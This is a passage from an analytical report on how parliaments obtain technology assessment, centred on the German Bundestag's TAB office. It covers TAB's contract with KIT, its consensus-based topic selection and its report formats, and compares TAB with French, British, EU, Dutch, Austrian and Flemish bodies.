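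Business associations attacked the plan almost as soon as its outline was known. They warned of a "bureaucratic surveillance state" and objected to people from outside parliament sitting on the steering body. The trade unions thought the plan was too small to influence technology. Some critics of technology distrusted it because they thought it would ease technical progress and help to sell unpopular projects. The Bundestag never finished debating the report, and the CDU/CSU and FDP majority did most to defeat the plan in the budget committee.

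The fear that the office would run a surveillance state was implausible, given its proposed staff of thirty. The complaint about the steering body was more serious, because elected members would have shared control of a parliamentary office with unelected experts. Opponents called this rule by experts, and the design that eventually passed gave experts no seats on the body in charge.

### Three designs in 1989

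The Bundestag appointed a second commission in November 1987, again unanimously, and asked it to deal with the objections to the first plan. This time the commission could not agree, and it put three models to the vote.

| | Contracted institution | Unit inside the Bundestag | Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | CDU/CSU and FDP, the governing parties | SPD | Greens |
| Political control | The existing research committee, with a new name and the added task | A new committee for parliamentary technology advice, supported by a board of trustees | A leadership of members of parliament and outside experts, elected by the foundation's assembly |
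| Scientific work | A research institution outside parliament, working with a high degree of independence | About 15 staff employed by the Bundestag | An attached institute to follow studies and prepare them for parliament, and a permanent unit in the Bundestag to commission them |

Contracting an outside institution required the least change in parliament. It needed no new committee, and only one extra senior post to support the existing one. The Bundestag would get researchers who already knew the field, and it could decline to renew their contract if the work disappointed. According to the Bundestag's handbook (2025), keeping the office outside the administration was also meant to lower the risk of party influence on its work. The main danger was that researchers employed elsewhere might be slow to learn what members needed. The operator might also have interests of its own, and the research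 committee would have to steer the office alongside its other business.

The in-house unit the SPD proposed would have put the researchers in the same building as the members. A committee with no other job would have had a reason to defend them, much as OTA's board was meant to defend OTA. But the parties might have tried to place their own people in a unit staffed by the Bundestag's administration, and its fifteen researchers would still have had to contract out much of the work. Petermann also doubted that an in-house unit would automatically have been closer to members, because he expected contact to depend on whether they found the advice useful.

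The Greens' proposed foundation would have given people outside parliament a secure role in running technology assessment, which the majority's model denied them, and made it hard for any parliamentary majority to control the work alone. But three bodies would have shared the work, making it hard to know whom to blame for a late or poor study. The foundation also gave outside experts a share of control, which had badly damaged the 1986 plan, and it had little chance of passing.

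### The vote and the contract

The Bundestag voted on technology assessment on 16 November 1989, a week after the Berlin Wall opened. The day began with a statement by Chancellor Helmut Kohl on Poland and East Germany. The technology assessment debate came in the evening and had one hour. According to the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 11/176* (1989), an SPD member invited Jürgen Rüttgers, who opened for the CDU/CSU, to see whether he could empty the chamber.

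Rüttgers promised a permanent advisory body without new committees or a new bureaucracy. Two days before his speech, two SPD members had told the press that there would be no permanent body, and a third interrupted the speech to call the planned one an "appendage of the federal government". The majority voted through its own model. Lenzer, who had headed the list of sponsors in 1973, was a sponsor again. Since then, his party had moved from opposition to government and from wanting a German OTA to wanting a contractor.

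Petermann asked at the time whether the Bundestag had found a home for technology assessment only to kill it. He saw the new model as a victory for politics over science, because a purely parliamentary committee would give the orders and the researchers would stay at a safe distance. The model left the administration and the balance of power among the committees untouched, and business associations stopped resisting it. He also thought that the leaders of the governing parties wanted to be done with the subject. These points help explain why the model passed, but they don't show that it was the best way to advise a parliament.

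Many institutions answered the call for tenders. In March 1990 the research committee chose the Department for Applied Systems Analysis at the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre, and a contract for a three-year pilot was signed on 29 August. TAB started with six researchers and about DM 4 million a year, far less than the 30 staff and DM 10 million in the 1986 plan.

The Bundestag adopted the legal basis, paragraph 56a of its rules of procedure, on 31 October 1990, two months after the contract. The paragraph makes the research committee responsible for commissioning technology assessments and preparing them for parliament. It allows the committee to use outside institutions but does not require it to, and it does not mention TAB. The office therefore depends on a rule of procedure, a contract and a line in the parliament's budget. This looks weaker than the position of OTA, which was established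 by an Act of Congress but still lost its funding.

In March 1993, before the pilot ended, the Bundestag made the arrangement permanent by consensus. The CDU/CSU, the FDP and the SPD proposed the motion, although the SPD had fought for a different model a little over three years earlier. The Bundestag committed itself to having an advisory body for technology assessment, but still chose the operator for a fixed term. By the time of the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2011), the SPD had praised TAB in a motion as a "successful example and international model".

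Grunwald recalls that many experts expected the experiment to fail fairly quickly. Support from both sides probably mattered more to its survival than its low cost. The largest parties on both sides had voted for TAB by 1993, before either could see it as the other's project. The Bundestag was spending about €2 million a year on TAB by 2005, which is almost exactly DM 4 million, so the budget had fallen after inflation. That may have helped, but OTA was also cheap and did not survive.

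### What ITAS is

The Karlsruhe department worked on systems analysis, the study of a large technical system as a whole, including its costs and side effects. In 1995 it became the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS). Its parent, the nuclear research centre, broadened its work and became the Karlsruhe Research Centre, which merged with the University of Karlsruhe in 2009 to form the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). KIT is both a state university and a national research centre in the Helmholtz Association, whose centres get most of their basic funding from the federal government.

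ITAS researches technology and society for many clients besides the Bundestag, sometimes within projects that are developing new technologies. It also publishes a journal, *Technikfolgenabschätzung – Theorie und Praxis* (now *TATuP*), whose news items date back to at least 1992 (*Nachrichten*). It has a place in the EPTA network through TAB.

TAB is a small part of this institute. It had seven and a half research posts in 2003 and eight scientists in 2012. Its contract requires it to work where the Bundestag sits, now Berlin, about 500 kilometres from Karlsruhe. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* lists it as an independent scientific unit of ITAS, with which it shares research and the development of methods. Eight people cannot be experts on gene therapy, power grids and farm machinery, so they draw on the knowledge of colleagues in Karlsruhe, and outside experts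 write reports on points that neither group knows well enough. The heads of TAB have also come from ITAS. Herbert Paschen, a former head of the institute, led TAB until the end of 2001, and Grunwald has led both since January 2002.

### An operator with interests of its own

In 1969 the panel of the National Academy of Sciences objected to agencies that evaluated the technologies they promoted. The German arrangement invites the same objection. In 1990 the Bundestag gave technology assessment to a nuclear research centre, in a country where plans for a reactor at Wyhl had helped to turn much of the public against nuclear power. KIT, which operates TAB, still works on many of the subjects that TAB may have to assess, so a discouraging report could hurt KIT's own laboratories. For example, TAB has reported on the prospects for nuclear fusion, and KIT has a fusion research programme.

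Under the contract, TAB's head is responsible for the scientific results and does not take instructions from KIT's leadership in running the office. Grunwald explains that this clause is meant to stop the operator from using TAB to lobby for itself. The head alone chooses the staff, and KIT can appoint the head only with the committee's agreement. Parliament cannot tell the researchers what to find either. *TAB*, ITAS's page on the office, describes the same division of labour, in which the committee decides on the work programme and approves the final reports, and the director is responsible for the findings.

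The Bundestag's control over money and topics further limits KIT's influence on TAB. Until 2002, about half of the Bundestag's funds for technology assessment went to outside expert reports, and the committee's secretariat, not KIT, managed that half. TAB proposed the experts, and a group with one member from each party had to approve them. KIT also has no say in what TAB studies. The committee picks the topics by consensus, so TAB would study one of KIT's own technologies only if every party agreed.

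The clause protects well against an order from KIT's leadership, but less well against unspoken pressure. TAB's staff are KIT employees, and some may want to work in Karlsruhe when their time in Berlin ends. The clause frees Grunwald from instructions only in his work for TAB. As the institute's director, he depends on KIT for money and posts like any other director. A researcher might therefore soften a sentence about KIT's work without being asked. The contract requires TAB to disclose its assumptions and value judgements, which helps because readers can then see where a judgement came from.

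The SPD's old complaint about an appendage of the government also has some force, because TAB is supposed to strengthen parliament against the executive but belongs to KIT, which gets much of its money from the executive. The accounts by Grunwald, Petermann, and Paschen and colleagues report no case in which KIT or a ministry put pressure on TAB. But all of these writers worked for TAB, so their accounts are weak evidence that it never happened.

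An in-house office would have removed the conflict with KIT but brought the researchers closer to the parties. The Bundestag gave priority to protecting them from the parties. This was a defensible choice, given how OTA suffered in the 1970s from having board members' aides inside the office.

### Is the tender real competition?

The Bundestag's other protection is that it can change the operator. So far, the Karlsruhe institute has held every contract, although TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag* shows that the institute's partners have changed.

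| Contract period | Partners of the Karlsruhe institute |
|---|---|
| 1990–1993 (pilot) | None |
| 1993–2003 | None |
| 2003–2013 | Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research |
| 2013–2018 | Helmholtz Centre for Environmental Research; Institute for Futures Studies and Technology Assessment (IZT); VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik |
| 2018–2028 | IZT; VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik |

Grunwald describes an open competition for the contract every five years. The early record is less clear. Paschen and colleagues report that the Bundestag extended the contract in 1993 and signed a new one in 1998, but they mention competing applicants only for 1990 and 2002. The best evidence of real competition is from 2002, when the committee advertised in the national press, invited five applicants to present their plans on 15 May, and chose one on 12 June. In 2018 it again heard the applicants and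 decided unanimously. Since the opposition parties agreed to the choice, it is unlikely that the government was simply protecting a favourite.

Still, the incumbent has a large advantage because members already know its staff, who understand how the committee works. A new operator would have to recruit a team and set up in Berlin for a contract that might last only five years. Karlsruhe had an advantage even in 1990. *Die politische Relevanz der Technologiefolgenabschätzung* (Böhret and Franz 1985), an article on technology assessment in politics, appeared while the first commission was at work. Its co-author Peter Franz had just joined the Karlsruhe department, five years before it bid. Few German institutes have this kind of experience, and some of those that do have joined the Karlsruhe bid, which gives them less reason to compete with it.

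The tender has changed what TAB does more than who runs it. With the 2003 contract, the committee added reports on future technologies, comparisons of policy in other countries and studies of fast-moving areas of innovation. The Fraunhofer institute took the lead on these. Today VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik tracks early technical trends, and IZT organises dialogues with groups outside parliament. The committee must renew the contract every five years, which gives it a regular chance to ask for new kinds of work, whereas OTA's board had no comparable deadline.

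So the tender lets the committee review the operator's work quite well, but it is less effective at creating competition. The committee can legally replace the operator, but it would risk losing TAB's experienced staff, whom the operator employs. A guarantee that these staff could transfer to the winning bidder would make it easier for a newcomer to bid and for the committee to choose one. The committee renewed the contract on the existing terms in June 2023 and must choose an operator again before 31 August 2028.

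## How does TAB turn a request into a report?

Members of the Bundestag propose the topics, TAB's researchers carry out the studies, and the research committee accepts the finished reports. The quickest recent study took about two months, while one of the slowest was still unfinished after two and a half years.

### From call to shortlist

About every 18 months, the committee invites all other committees and all parliamentary groups to suggest topics. A parliamentary group consists of the members of one party, or of close allies such as the CDU and CSU. Recent rounds have usually brought in 40 to 50 requests, according to Grunwald, and TAB can handle about twelve. In 2012, EPTA reported close to 70 suggestions for twelve places.

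TAB responds to each request with a written statement. TAB's *Working method* explains that the researchers consider whether science can answer the question, and what aims, content and methods a study might have. They then draft a programme for the whole period that fits their staff and budget. Grunwald insists that choosing topics is a political act that belongs to parliament. The draft still gives TAB some influence, because a request that the researchers call unworkable is unlikely to be approved, and members start negotiating from TAB's list.

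The bargaining takes place in a small group of rapporteurs, the committee members who handle technology assessment for their colleagues. Each parliamentary group sends one person, whatever its size. TAB's *Constructive working meeting with the rapporteurs group on Technology Assessment* (2025) lists the current rapporteurs, who come from the CDU/CSU, the AfD, the SPD, the Greens and The Left. The committee's chair, Karl Lauterbach of the SPD, joins them. These six people meet TAB once a month while parliament is sitting and prepare all the committee's decisions about it, so they largely direct TAB's work for the whole Bundestag.

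### What the consensus rule protects, and what it may block

Under an ordinary majority vote, the governing parties could fill all twelve places with their own requests and leave out anything awkward for a minister. The consensus rule stops them from passing a programme the opposition rejects, which Grunwald gives as the reason for the rule.

Consensus alone doesn't guarantee the opposition any studies, though, because every group can block a request, including the governing parties. The opposition probably gains more from the committee adopting a whole programme at once. If the governing parties refuse all of the opposition's topics, they can expect the opposition to refuse theirs, and then nobody gets a study, so both sides have a reason to trade. Grunwald reports that the political discussion sometimes shifts or adjusts the topics TAB has drafted.

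EPTA's 2012 account also mentions a formal threshold, under which a proposal passes when a third of the committee's members do not oppose it. Taken literally, this would let a third of the committee obtain a study against the wishes of everyone else. The wording is loose, and more recent descriptions mention only consensus. But a parliament that wanted to copy the German model would have to decide whether a third of the committee could start a study or block one, because the first rule would make unwelcome topics easier to study and the second would make them harder.

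The rule is most likely to keep out topics on which one party expects any honest answer to hurt it. A group may also agree to a subject only after the others have narrowed the question enough to make it harmless. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because TAB's announcement of its latest programme named the topics that had succeeded but not the requests that had failed. The rule does not exclude everything contentious, since TAB has studied autonomous weapons and gene drives, and the committee has recently ordered studies of military quantum technology and of research that could help someone make biological weapons.

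The current rapporteurs have to find agreement between the far-right AfD and The Left. Grunwald writes that the rise of populist parties has not harmed TAB so far, and points to the unanimous renewal of its contract in 2023. That vote came before the 2025 election, so the 2026 topic round is better evidence about the current parliament.

### The 2026/27 round

Lauterbach opened the round in spring 2026, and the groups and committees sent in around 50 proposals. TAB drew up project plans, the rapporteurs made a preliminary selection, and the committee approved the programme on 24 June.

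The 50 or so proposals led to three full projects and nine short studies, which TAB calls TA-Kompakt. Six more topics will each get a brief. If every proposal covered a separate topic, about one in seventeen became a full project and nearly two thirds led to nothing. If TAB merged overlapping proposals, a proposal's chances were somewhat better.

The twelve studies include work on deep geothermal energy, antibiotic resistance, the health effects of tiny plastic particles, recycling in construction, and research with both civilian and military uses. About a third concern AI. TAB will start the first projects in late 2026 and work through the list until the end of 2027, so some members will wait more than a year for work on their topic to begin.

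They had already waited a long time for the round itself. The previous one ended in July 2024, when the committee chose twelve topics, so the gap was almost two years instead of 18 months. The early election of 2025 probably caused the delay. A new committee formed only in May 2025, and its rapporteurs did not begin their monthly meetings until September.

TAB has thus had room for about twelve topics since at least 2012, but nine of the current twelve are short studies. This may make the required consensus easier to reach, because five parliamentary groups are easier to satisfy with twelve topics than with five or six large ones. However, TAB investigates fewer subjects thoroughly.

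### How a study proceeds

According to the Bundestag's handbook, the committee agrees on a budget and timetable for each study with TAB's head. The project team then reads the research and talks to specialists, partly to learn where scientists disagree and what interest groups want.

Some requests are too vague to investigate as they stand, so TAB occasionally carries out a preliminary study, which reviews existing knowledge and lets the members narrow the question. TAB took a similar approach to the question of whether complex systems are a benefit or a burden, proposing to look at the energy sector and identifying five possible subjects within it.

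TAB then identifies the central questions and suggests to the committee which outside experts or institutes should write a paper on each. The rapporteurs discuss who should get the work, and TAB puts some of the papers out to tender. For a study of how governments could spot crises earlier, TAB evaluated four expert papers and the results of a public discussion with specialists. It also analysed how well the health and transport systems would withstand a crisis. During a project, the team may hold workshops in the Bundestag on interim results, often with companies, public authorities or civil society groups, and sometimes with citizens.

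TAB writes the report using material supplied by the experts. Its staff judge the experts' papers, cut them down to what parliament needs and usually add policy options with their likely consequences. In its deepfake study, for example, TAB identified gaps in the law and discussed what engineers, the state and civil society could each do about deepfakes.

An option can be hard to distinguish from a recommendation. TAB's activity report for 2023 describes a study of recycled materials in which researchers compared regulation, economic instruments and voluntary cooperation, and concluded that a well-matched mix of all three was particularly effective. A minister who favoured voluntary cooperation alone would reasonably read that as advice against it.

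### Acceptance without endorsement

The rapporteurs read and comment on the final report, then advise the committee on whether to accept and publish it. Acceptance means only that TAB has delivered what the committee ordered, so members who accept a report can still criticize its findings in debate.

This makes agreement much easier, since the parties would rarely be unanimous about what a report on energy or genetics implies. But the rapporteurs also apply the consensus principle to acceptance, when they already know the results. In theory, a group that disliked a finding could delay the report. The 2025 election delayed several reports, which were ready for acceptance when the rapporteurs started meeting again that autumn. They dealt with the early-warning work first. Before the end of the year, they discussed a report on climate-friendly shipping and a short study of plastic waste in the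 oceans. Both were on the committee's agenda for 28 January 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 14. Sitzung* (2026).

Final reports normally appear as official Bundestag papers, which any committee can take up, and TAB puts them online for free. Some are discussed several times. The Bundestag debated TAB's report on data mining, the automated search for patterns in large data sets, in a full sitting in April 2023. The research committee discussed it in June and the digital affairs committee in November. Committees other than the research committee often lead the discussion. Between 2010 and 2016, the economics committee led the discussion of ten TAB reports and the research committee led eight.

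### Long reports, short studies and briefs

TAB's early reports normally ran to several hundred pages. The five reports it published in 2023 totaled 1,000 pages, or about 200 each. Since then, the short formats have become more important.

| Format | Who picks the subject | Length and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Full TA project | The committee, by consensus | Often a book-length report; may take years |
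| TA-Kompakt study | The committee, by consensus | Narrower and less detailed; from two months to more than a year |
| TAB-Fokus | Accompanies a full report | Four-page summary in German and English |
| Topic brief | Mostly TAB's own team | About ten pages; 18 in 2024 and 2025 |
| Foresight Report | The rapporteurs, who set a plan to 2028 | Three a year, each on one infrastructure system |
| Resilience Dossier | The rapporteurs | One a year, on a single problem within such a system |

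In early February 2023, the committee asked TAB to produce an overview of ChatGPT within two months. The committee discussed the result in public on 26 April. TAB says the overview's success helped persuade it to offer TA-Kompakt studies, which are short studies on urgent subjects.

The first study to carry the new name, on nuclear fusion, went more slowly. TAB began it in December 2023 and planned to finish by March 2024, but it came out in January 2025. That took 13 months, which is not much faster than the 18 months or more that critics held against OTA. A short format reduces the work but does not ensure that a report arrives on time.

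Full projects can take far longer. TAB held a workshop on hydrogen partnerships with developing countries in May 2023, and the project was still running at the end of 2025. A Bundestag term normally lasts four years, so the members who ask for a large study may have lost their seats before it appears. Grunwald estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of committee members are new after each election, and that most newcomers have never heard of TAB.

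### Looking for trouble early

Members can only request reports on subjects they already know about. TAB has therefore run a horizon scan since 2013 to look for new technologies and social trends and assess their possible effects. In 2023, the team wrote 36 short sketches and developed ten into topic briefs, choosing those that mattered most in public debate or might require legislation.

The researchers mostly choose the subjects in this part of the work. This is a useful exception to Grunwald's principle that the choice belongs to politicians, because a subject that one party might veto as a full project can still reach members as a ten-page brief. However, the topics of the six briefs from the 2026 round came from parliament.

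Some briefs seem to have led to larger studies. In 2023 TAB published a brief on software that analyses data about employees, and it later completed a TA-Kompakt study of the software's use in public administration. A brief on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, also preceded a short study of their supply. This sequence is consistent with the scan working, though the members may have had other reasons to ask for these studies.

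In 2023, TAB introduced the Resilience Radar, which examines whole systems that society depends on, three in each cycle. The first cycle covered energy, food and farming, and transport, and the second covered education and research, health, and water. The third includes TAB's *Infrastruktursystem Staat und Verwaltung* (2026), on government and public administration, and reports on waste and on finance and insurance.

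For each system, staff and outside experts describe the main trends and the risks that could spread through it. They also look for earlier choices that now make change difficult (path dependencies), a problem close to what Collingridge meant by entrenchment. The report ends with three candidates for closer study. The rapporteurs choose one subject from a cycle for a Resilience Check, in which experts identify weak points and develop scenarios up to 2050. The first check, on water management in farming, led to a dossier in autumn 2025. The next was on cybersecurity in research.

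So far, the Radar seems better at giving an overview than at finding anything unexpected. TAB's summaries of the first six reports list cyberattacks or similar digital threats as a danger in five of the six systems. That may well be correct, but members could have learned it without a new instrument. The checks are likely to be more useful because they apply the method to a problem small enough for a committee to act on.

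### Staff, money and output

TAB's activity report for 2024 and 2025 (TAB, 2026) gives no total for its staff or budget. TAB had eight scientists in 2012, but the team has changed since then. An economist joined in May 2024, partly to make up for the deputy head's retirement, and a data scientist from ITAS has helped TAB test AI tools since February 2025.

The best guide to TAB's budget is an older release carried by the science news service idw, which announced that a Bundestag decision would raise it to about €2.6 million, presumably per year. The release probably dates from 2018 or earlier, because it names the Helmholtz Centre for Environmental Research as a partner, and inflation has since reduced what the money can buy. After adjusting for inflation, the sum was less than a tenth of OTA's 1995 budget.

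In 2024 and 2025, TAB completed eight full projects and six short studies. It also published 18 topic briefs, six Foresight Reports and its first Resilience Dossier. Three of the fourteen studies are also listed as completed in its report for 2023, apparently because the work ended in one year and was published in the next, so adding up the yearly totals would count them twice.

If TAB's budget was still €2.6 million a year, it had about €5.2 million for the two years. That is at most about €370,000 for each of the fourteen studies, because the budget also covered the briefs and the early-warning work.

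## What other arrangements have parliaments chosen, and how have they fared?

Few parliaments have hired an outside operator as the Bundestag did. In France, members of parliament lead the studies themselves. The United Kingdom has an office inside Parliament, the European Parliament buys studies from outside researchers, and the Dutch institute belongs to the national academy of sciences. Austria's arrangement is the most similar to Germany's, because its parliament has a contract with an existing research institute.

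The arrangements differ in who owns the body, who picks the topics, who writes the reports, who funds the work and who can end it. In Germany, KIT employs the researchers who write the reports, the parliamentary groups agree on the topics, and the Bundestag funds the work and can replace KIT as the operator.

| | OPECST (France) | POST (United Kingdom) | STOA (European Parliament) | Rathenau Institute (Netherlands) | ITA contract (Austria) |
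|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Both chambers | Both houses | The European Parliament | The academy of sciences | The academy of sciences |
| Who picks topics | Parliamentary committees refer them | Staff, advised by a board of members and experts | A panel of members | The institute's own board | The researchers |
| Who writes | Deputies and senators | Staff and visiting doctoral students | Mostly outside researchers | The institute's researchers | Researchers in Vienna and Karlsruhe |
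| Who pays | The two chambers | Parliament; outside funders pay the students | The European Parliament | Mainly a ministry | Parliament |
| Who may end it | Parliament, by changing the law | The two houses | The European Parliament | Probably the government, which set it up | Parliament, by not renewing the contract |
| Size and output | 36 members; reports and shorter scientific notes | 13 permanent staff; about 30 major briefings a year | Studies, foresight projects and events | Studies and public debates | 13 authors and six new topics in the May 2026 report |

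Costs are harder to compare than formal rules. *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (Bennett, 2026) describes POST's staffing but doesn't give its budget. OPECST's cost would be hard to state in any case, because politicians who already draw a salary do much of the work.

### Members, staff or contractors

France's OPECST, which Parliament created by law, is a delegation of 18 deputies and 18 senators, according to the Assemblée nationale's *L’Office parlementaire d’évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques*. A council of 24 scientific experts assists it, according to AJSPI, the French association of science journalists. Members act as rapporteurs for each study. OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 216* (2025) records a deputy and a senator presenting a report on the energy mix that the National Assembly's economic affairs committee had requested.

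The same committee's chair asked OPECST in September 2025 to study the risks of acetamiprid, a contested insecticide. The deputy Emeric Salmon and the senator Michaël Weber presented their draft on 30 April 2026, according to the minutes of OPECST (2026). Salmon belongs to the far-right National Rally and Weber to the Socialists, so neither party can easily dismiss the note as the other's work. The rapporteurs also learn the subject well enough to argue about it in their own chambers, which outside researchers cannot do. But two politicians may agree on a text by leaving out what divides them, and a sceptical reader has more reason to check their science than a research institute's. The note also took about seven months, so having politicians write it did not make the work fast.

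POST relies on doctoral students. About 30 come each year for three months, funded by outside research bodies, and a permanent staff member supervises each one. Bennett, who heads the office, describes a 13-week routine for its standard briefing, the POSTnote. The student reads the main literature and interviews at most 15 people, then finishes a first draft with the supervisor by week eight. Two parliamentary colleagues check the draft for impartiality before it goes to outside reviewers, including the relevant government department and people with opposing views. The text can be up to 3,600 words, plus a summary, and POST adds no conclusions or recommendations of its own.

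This method lets eight research staff produce about 30 major briefings a year. But fifteen interviews and a short literature review, while enough to describe a debate, are seldom enough to settle a disputed point, and the person who has just learned the subject usually leaves when the briefing is finished. POST answers members' questions about its recent publications but refers most other questions to the parliamentary libraries.

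Members can suggest topics to POST, and its staff rank them by usefulness to Parliament, timing, the value POST could add, and overlap with the libraries' work. A board of members from both houses and outside experts then discusses the shortlist. POST's *Editorial policy* makes the authors and the head responsible for the final choice. No British party therefore has the veto that the consensus rule gives each group in the Bundestag, but the parties also have less of a stake in the programme because they did not have to negotiate it.

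Committees and individual members of the European Parliament propose subjects for STOA to study, and a panel of members chooses among them, usually on the advice of its bureau. According to EPTA, the panel has to consider a subject's relevance to Parliament's work, its scientific interest and its strategic importance. Because STOA commissions outside researchers, it can hire a specialist in batteries one year and in gene editing the next. But much of what the contractors learn stays with them, so a member with a question two years later may find nobody at Parliament who worked on the study.

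### Institutes that belong to an academy

The Dutch government set up the Rathenau Institute's predecessor in 1986. *Shaping the impact* (Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez, 2003), a study of eight European bodies, reports that the institute serves the public as well as parliament and may also advise the government. Its board can choose questions that no committee has asked. One of the new Dutch projects on EPTA's website is called "Does convenience serve people?", a question that a legislator amending a bill would be unlikely to ask.

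In exchange for this freedom, the institute depends on the executive for money. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez found that its core funding came through a ministry. An academy can protect researchers from an angry minister, but it cannot replace that funding. A parliament that wants advice to help it check the government may be uncomfortable with this arrangement, much as some Social Democrats were with TAB.

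Austria's parliament instead commissions work from the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, which partners with ITAS. The two institutes monitor new developments and report every six months. The latest report, *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Fischer, Frey and colleagues, 2026), covers six new topics, including quantum sensors, biopesticides and the crowding of Earth's orbit, and updates twelve older ones. Seven of its thirteen authors work at ITAS in Karlsruhe.

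In Austria, the researchers choose the topics. They search journals, conference papers and foresight reports, partly with software, and compare the results with what parliament is likely to discuss in the next 6 to 18 months. Topics also need a connection to Austria, such as a local industry or problem. The team then chooses six at a workshop. In Germany, politicians choose the topics. The difference makes sense if the Austrian reports mainly help members decide what to ask for next, and ITA's *Forever chemicals, financial influencers, glacier melt* (2025) says that they propose topics for further study. The reports resemble TAB's horizon scan more than its full projects.

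The contract is a cheap way for a small parliament to begin technology assessment, but it limits the research. Fischer and colleagues write that they lack the resources for patent analysis or large surveys, so they have to rely on work that others have published.

### What the bodies share through EPTA

The Austrian team also reads studies that other parliaments have commissioned. It recommended twelve of those that EPTA members had finished since November 2025 to Austrian MPs, on subjects such as face recognition in policing and what to do with old wind turbine blades. This lets a parliament that could not afford twelve studies of its own find out about work done elsewhere.

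*Cross-European Technology Assessment* traces EPTA to Lord Kennet, the chair of POST's advisory board, and lists six founding bodies in 1990: POST, OPECST, TAB, STOA, the Rathenau Institute and the Danish Board of Technology. EPTA is a loose network with a presidency that changes every year and a council of members of parliament or representatives of the offices' boards. Under its *Organisational rules*, any three members can start a joint project if they let the others join. A full member must work in Europe, serve a parliament, and have its own budget and secretariat. Associates don't have to meet all of these requirements, but they have no vote.

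EPTA now lists fourteen full members and ten associates, one more full member and two fewer associates than Grunwald counted. Spain and Luxembourg are among the full members, and Luxembourg will hold the presidency in 2027. Russia's upper house and the Mexican Congress's office, which appear as associates in an older list, are no longer listed. The growth in full membership shows that parliaments still find technology assessment attractive, but it is weaker evidence that they use the advice, because a body can meet every condition for membership even if no member of parliament reads its reports.

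### How researchers classify the bodies

EPTA sorts its members by where they are based: parliamentary committees, units in a parliament's administration, and independent institutes with a mandate to advise. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez thought whom a body serves mattered more. They called a body "instrumental" if parliament was its only or main client, and put OPECST, POST, STOA, TAB and the Flemish institute in this group. They called the Rathenau Institute, the Danish Board of Technology and TA-SWISS "discursive" because these were also supposed to encourage public debate.

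Each type has an advantage that is hard for the other to gain. Legislators tend to trust an instrumental office because they regard its information as their own. To keep that trust, the office has to avoid campaigning for its findings or embarrassing the majority. A discursive institute can seek allies among journalists, companies and citizens' groups, and those allies may influence politicians who would never have read the report. But legislators feel less attached to an institute that also works for others.

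Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez expected the political system to affect which type worked better. An instrumental office has the most influence where committees are strong and party discipline is weak, as in the US Congress, because a committee chair who is persuaded can change a bill. In most European parliaments, the government writes the bills and its majority passes them, so access to individual members gives an office less influence. The two researchers found that closer ties to parliament did not guarantee more influence on legislation. The few direct political effects they mention came from Denmark. These findings are based on what the heads of the bodies reported about their own work, so they are a better guide to how the offices see their role than to their actual influence.

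A later project, PACITA (2011–2015), used EU money to study existing bodies and encourage new ones. *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012) is a set of case studies edited for the project. *Embracing Variety* (Ganzevles, van Est and Nentwich, 2014) presents a model for describing all the bodies without forcing them into two types. The model records a body's links with parliament, government, science and wider society separately for the institution, the organisation and individual projects. For example, an institute may depend on a ministry for money but have members of parliament on its board and invite citizens to its workshops.

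After applying the model, van Est, Nentwich and colleagues concluded that parliamentary technology assessment is much broader than its name suggests. That description is fair, but van Est worked at the Rathenau Institute and Nentwich at ITA, two institutes with clients besides parliament, so they had some reason to prefer a broad definition. The model is also better at showing how bodies differ than which differences matter.

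Nentwich's 2016 *Parliamentary Technology Assessment Institutions and Practices* systematically compares fifteen bodies on features including the role of members, location, parliament's own competence to deal with the subject, financing, mission, legal status and the selection of topics. Even if each of these seven features could take only two forms, there would be 128 possible designs. Fifteen bodies can include only a small fraction of those designs, which makes it very hard to isolate the effect of any one feature.

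### How the Flemish parliament closed its institute

The parliament of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, created a technology assessment institute by decree in July 2000. It was later renamed the Institute Society and Technology (IST). According to EPTA, eight of its sixteen board members were members of parliament from various parties, and one of these eight chaired the board. IST advised members of parliament on subjects ranging from cyberharassment to energy use, and it organised public debates and technology festivals.

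In November 2010, the parliament's governing bureau set up a working group of politicians to evaluate IST and two other institutes linked to parliament, one on peace and one on children's rights. The Green representative walked out the following May, complaining that the group was prejudiced and had jumped to the idea of closing the institutes. On 24 October 2011, the bureau decided that IST would stop work by the end of 2012. This account comes from the Flanders entry in EPTA's comparison of its members.

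The parliament's stated reason was that it should not finance research that others could do better. It wanted to keep the advice but not the research, and considered copying Catalonia, but dropped that idea within months. In the Catalan model, a committee of members of parliament and scientific institutions chooses the subjects, and the institutions write the reports with their own staff. In July 2012, the Flemish government moved the research to VITO, a technological research institute, along with a significant part of IST's budget and an offer of work for its staff.

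The stated reason explains why the research moved, but not why the parliament kept no advisory service of its own. Delvenne, Charlier and colleagues, in *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies*, look for an explanation in party politics and economic policy. In the 1980s, Flemish trade unions and socialists demanded technology assessment in response to a government campaign for high-tech industry, and the socialist and green parties later took the lead in creating IST. Delvenne and colleagues argue that politicians may still associate technology assessment with the left, even though practitioners call their work neutral. They do not claim to have shown that this is why IST closed.

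The suspicion is plausible, and the Green walkout fits it. But the Flemish socialists were in the governing coalition in 2011, so the closure was not simply the right abolishing a project of the left. The other two institutes survived the review, so parliament was not closing its institutes across the board. IST seems to have had too few politicians who would insist on keeping it, even with eight on its board. Low use may have contributed, as it did with OTA, though parliament did not give it as a reason.

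Wallonia, the French-speaking region to the south, offers better evidence about demand. In 1994, a minister proposed giving technology assessment to the region's science policy council. The council completed four studies, never received a formal request from the parliament or the government, and gave up in 2002. A few years later, Delvenne led a new campaign that won support from several parties. It was then delayed for almost two years while two ministers argued over whether the proposed institute should serve Wallonia alone or all French-speaking Belgians. A decree was ready for the committees in spring 2014, but the parliament's term ended before they could pass it.

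### Has any arrangement lasted better?

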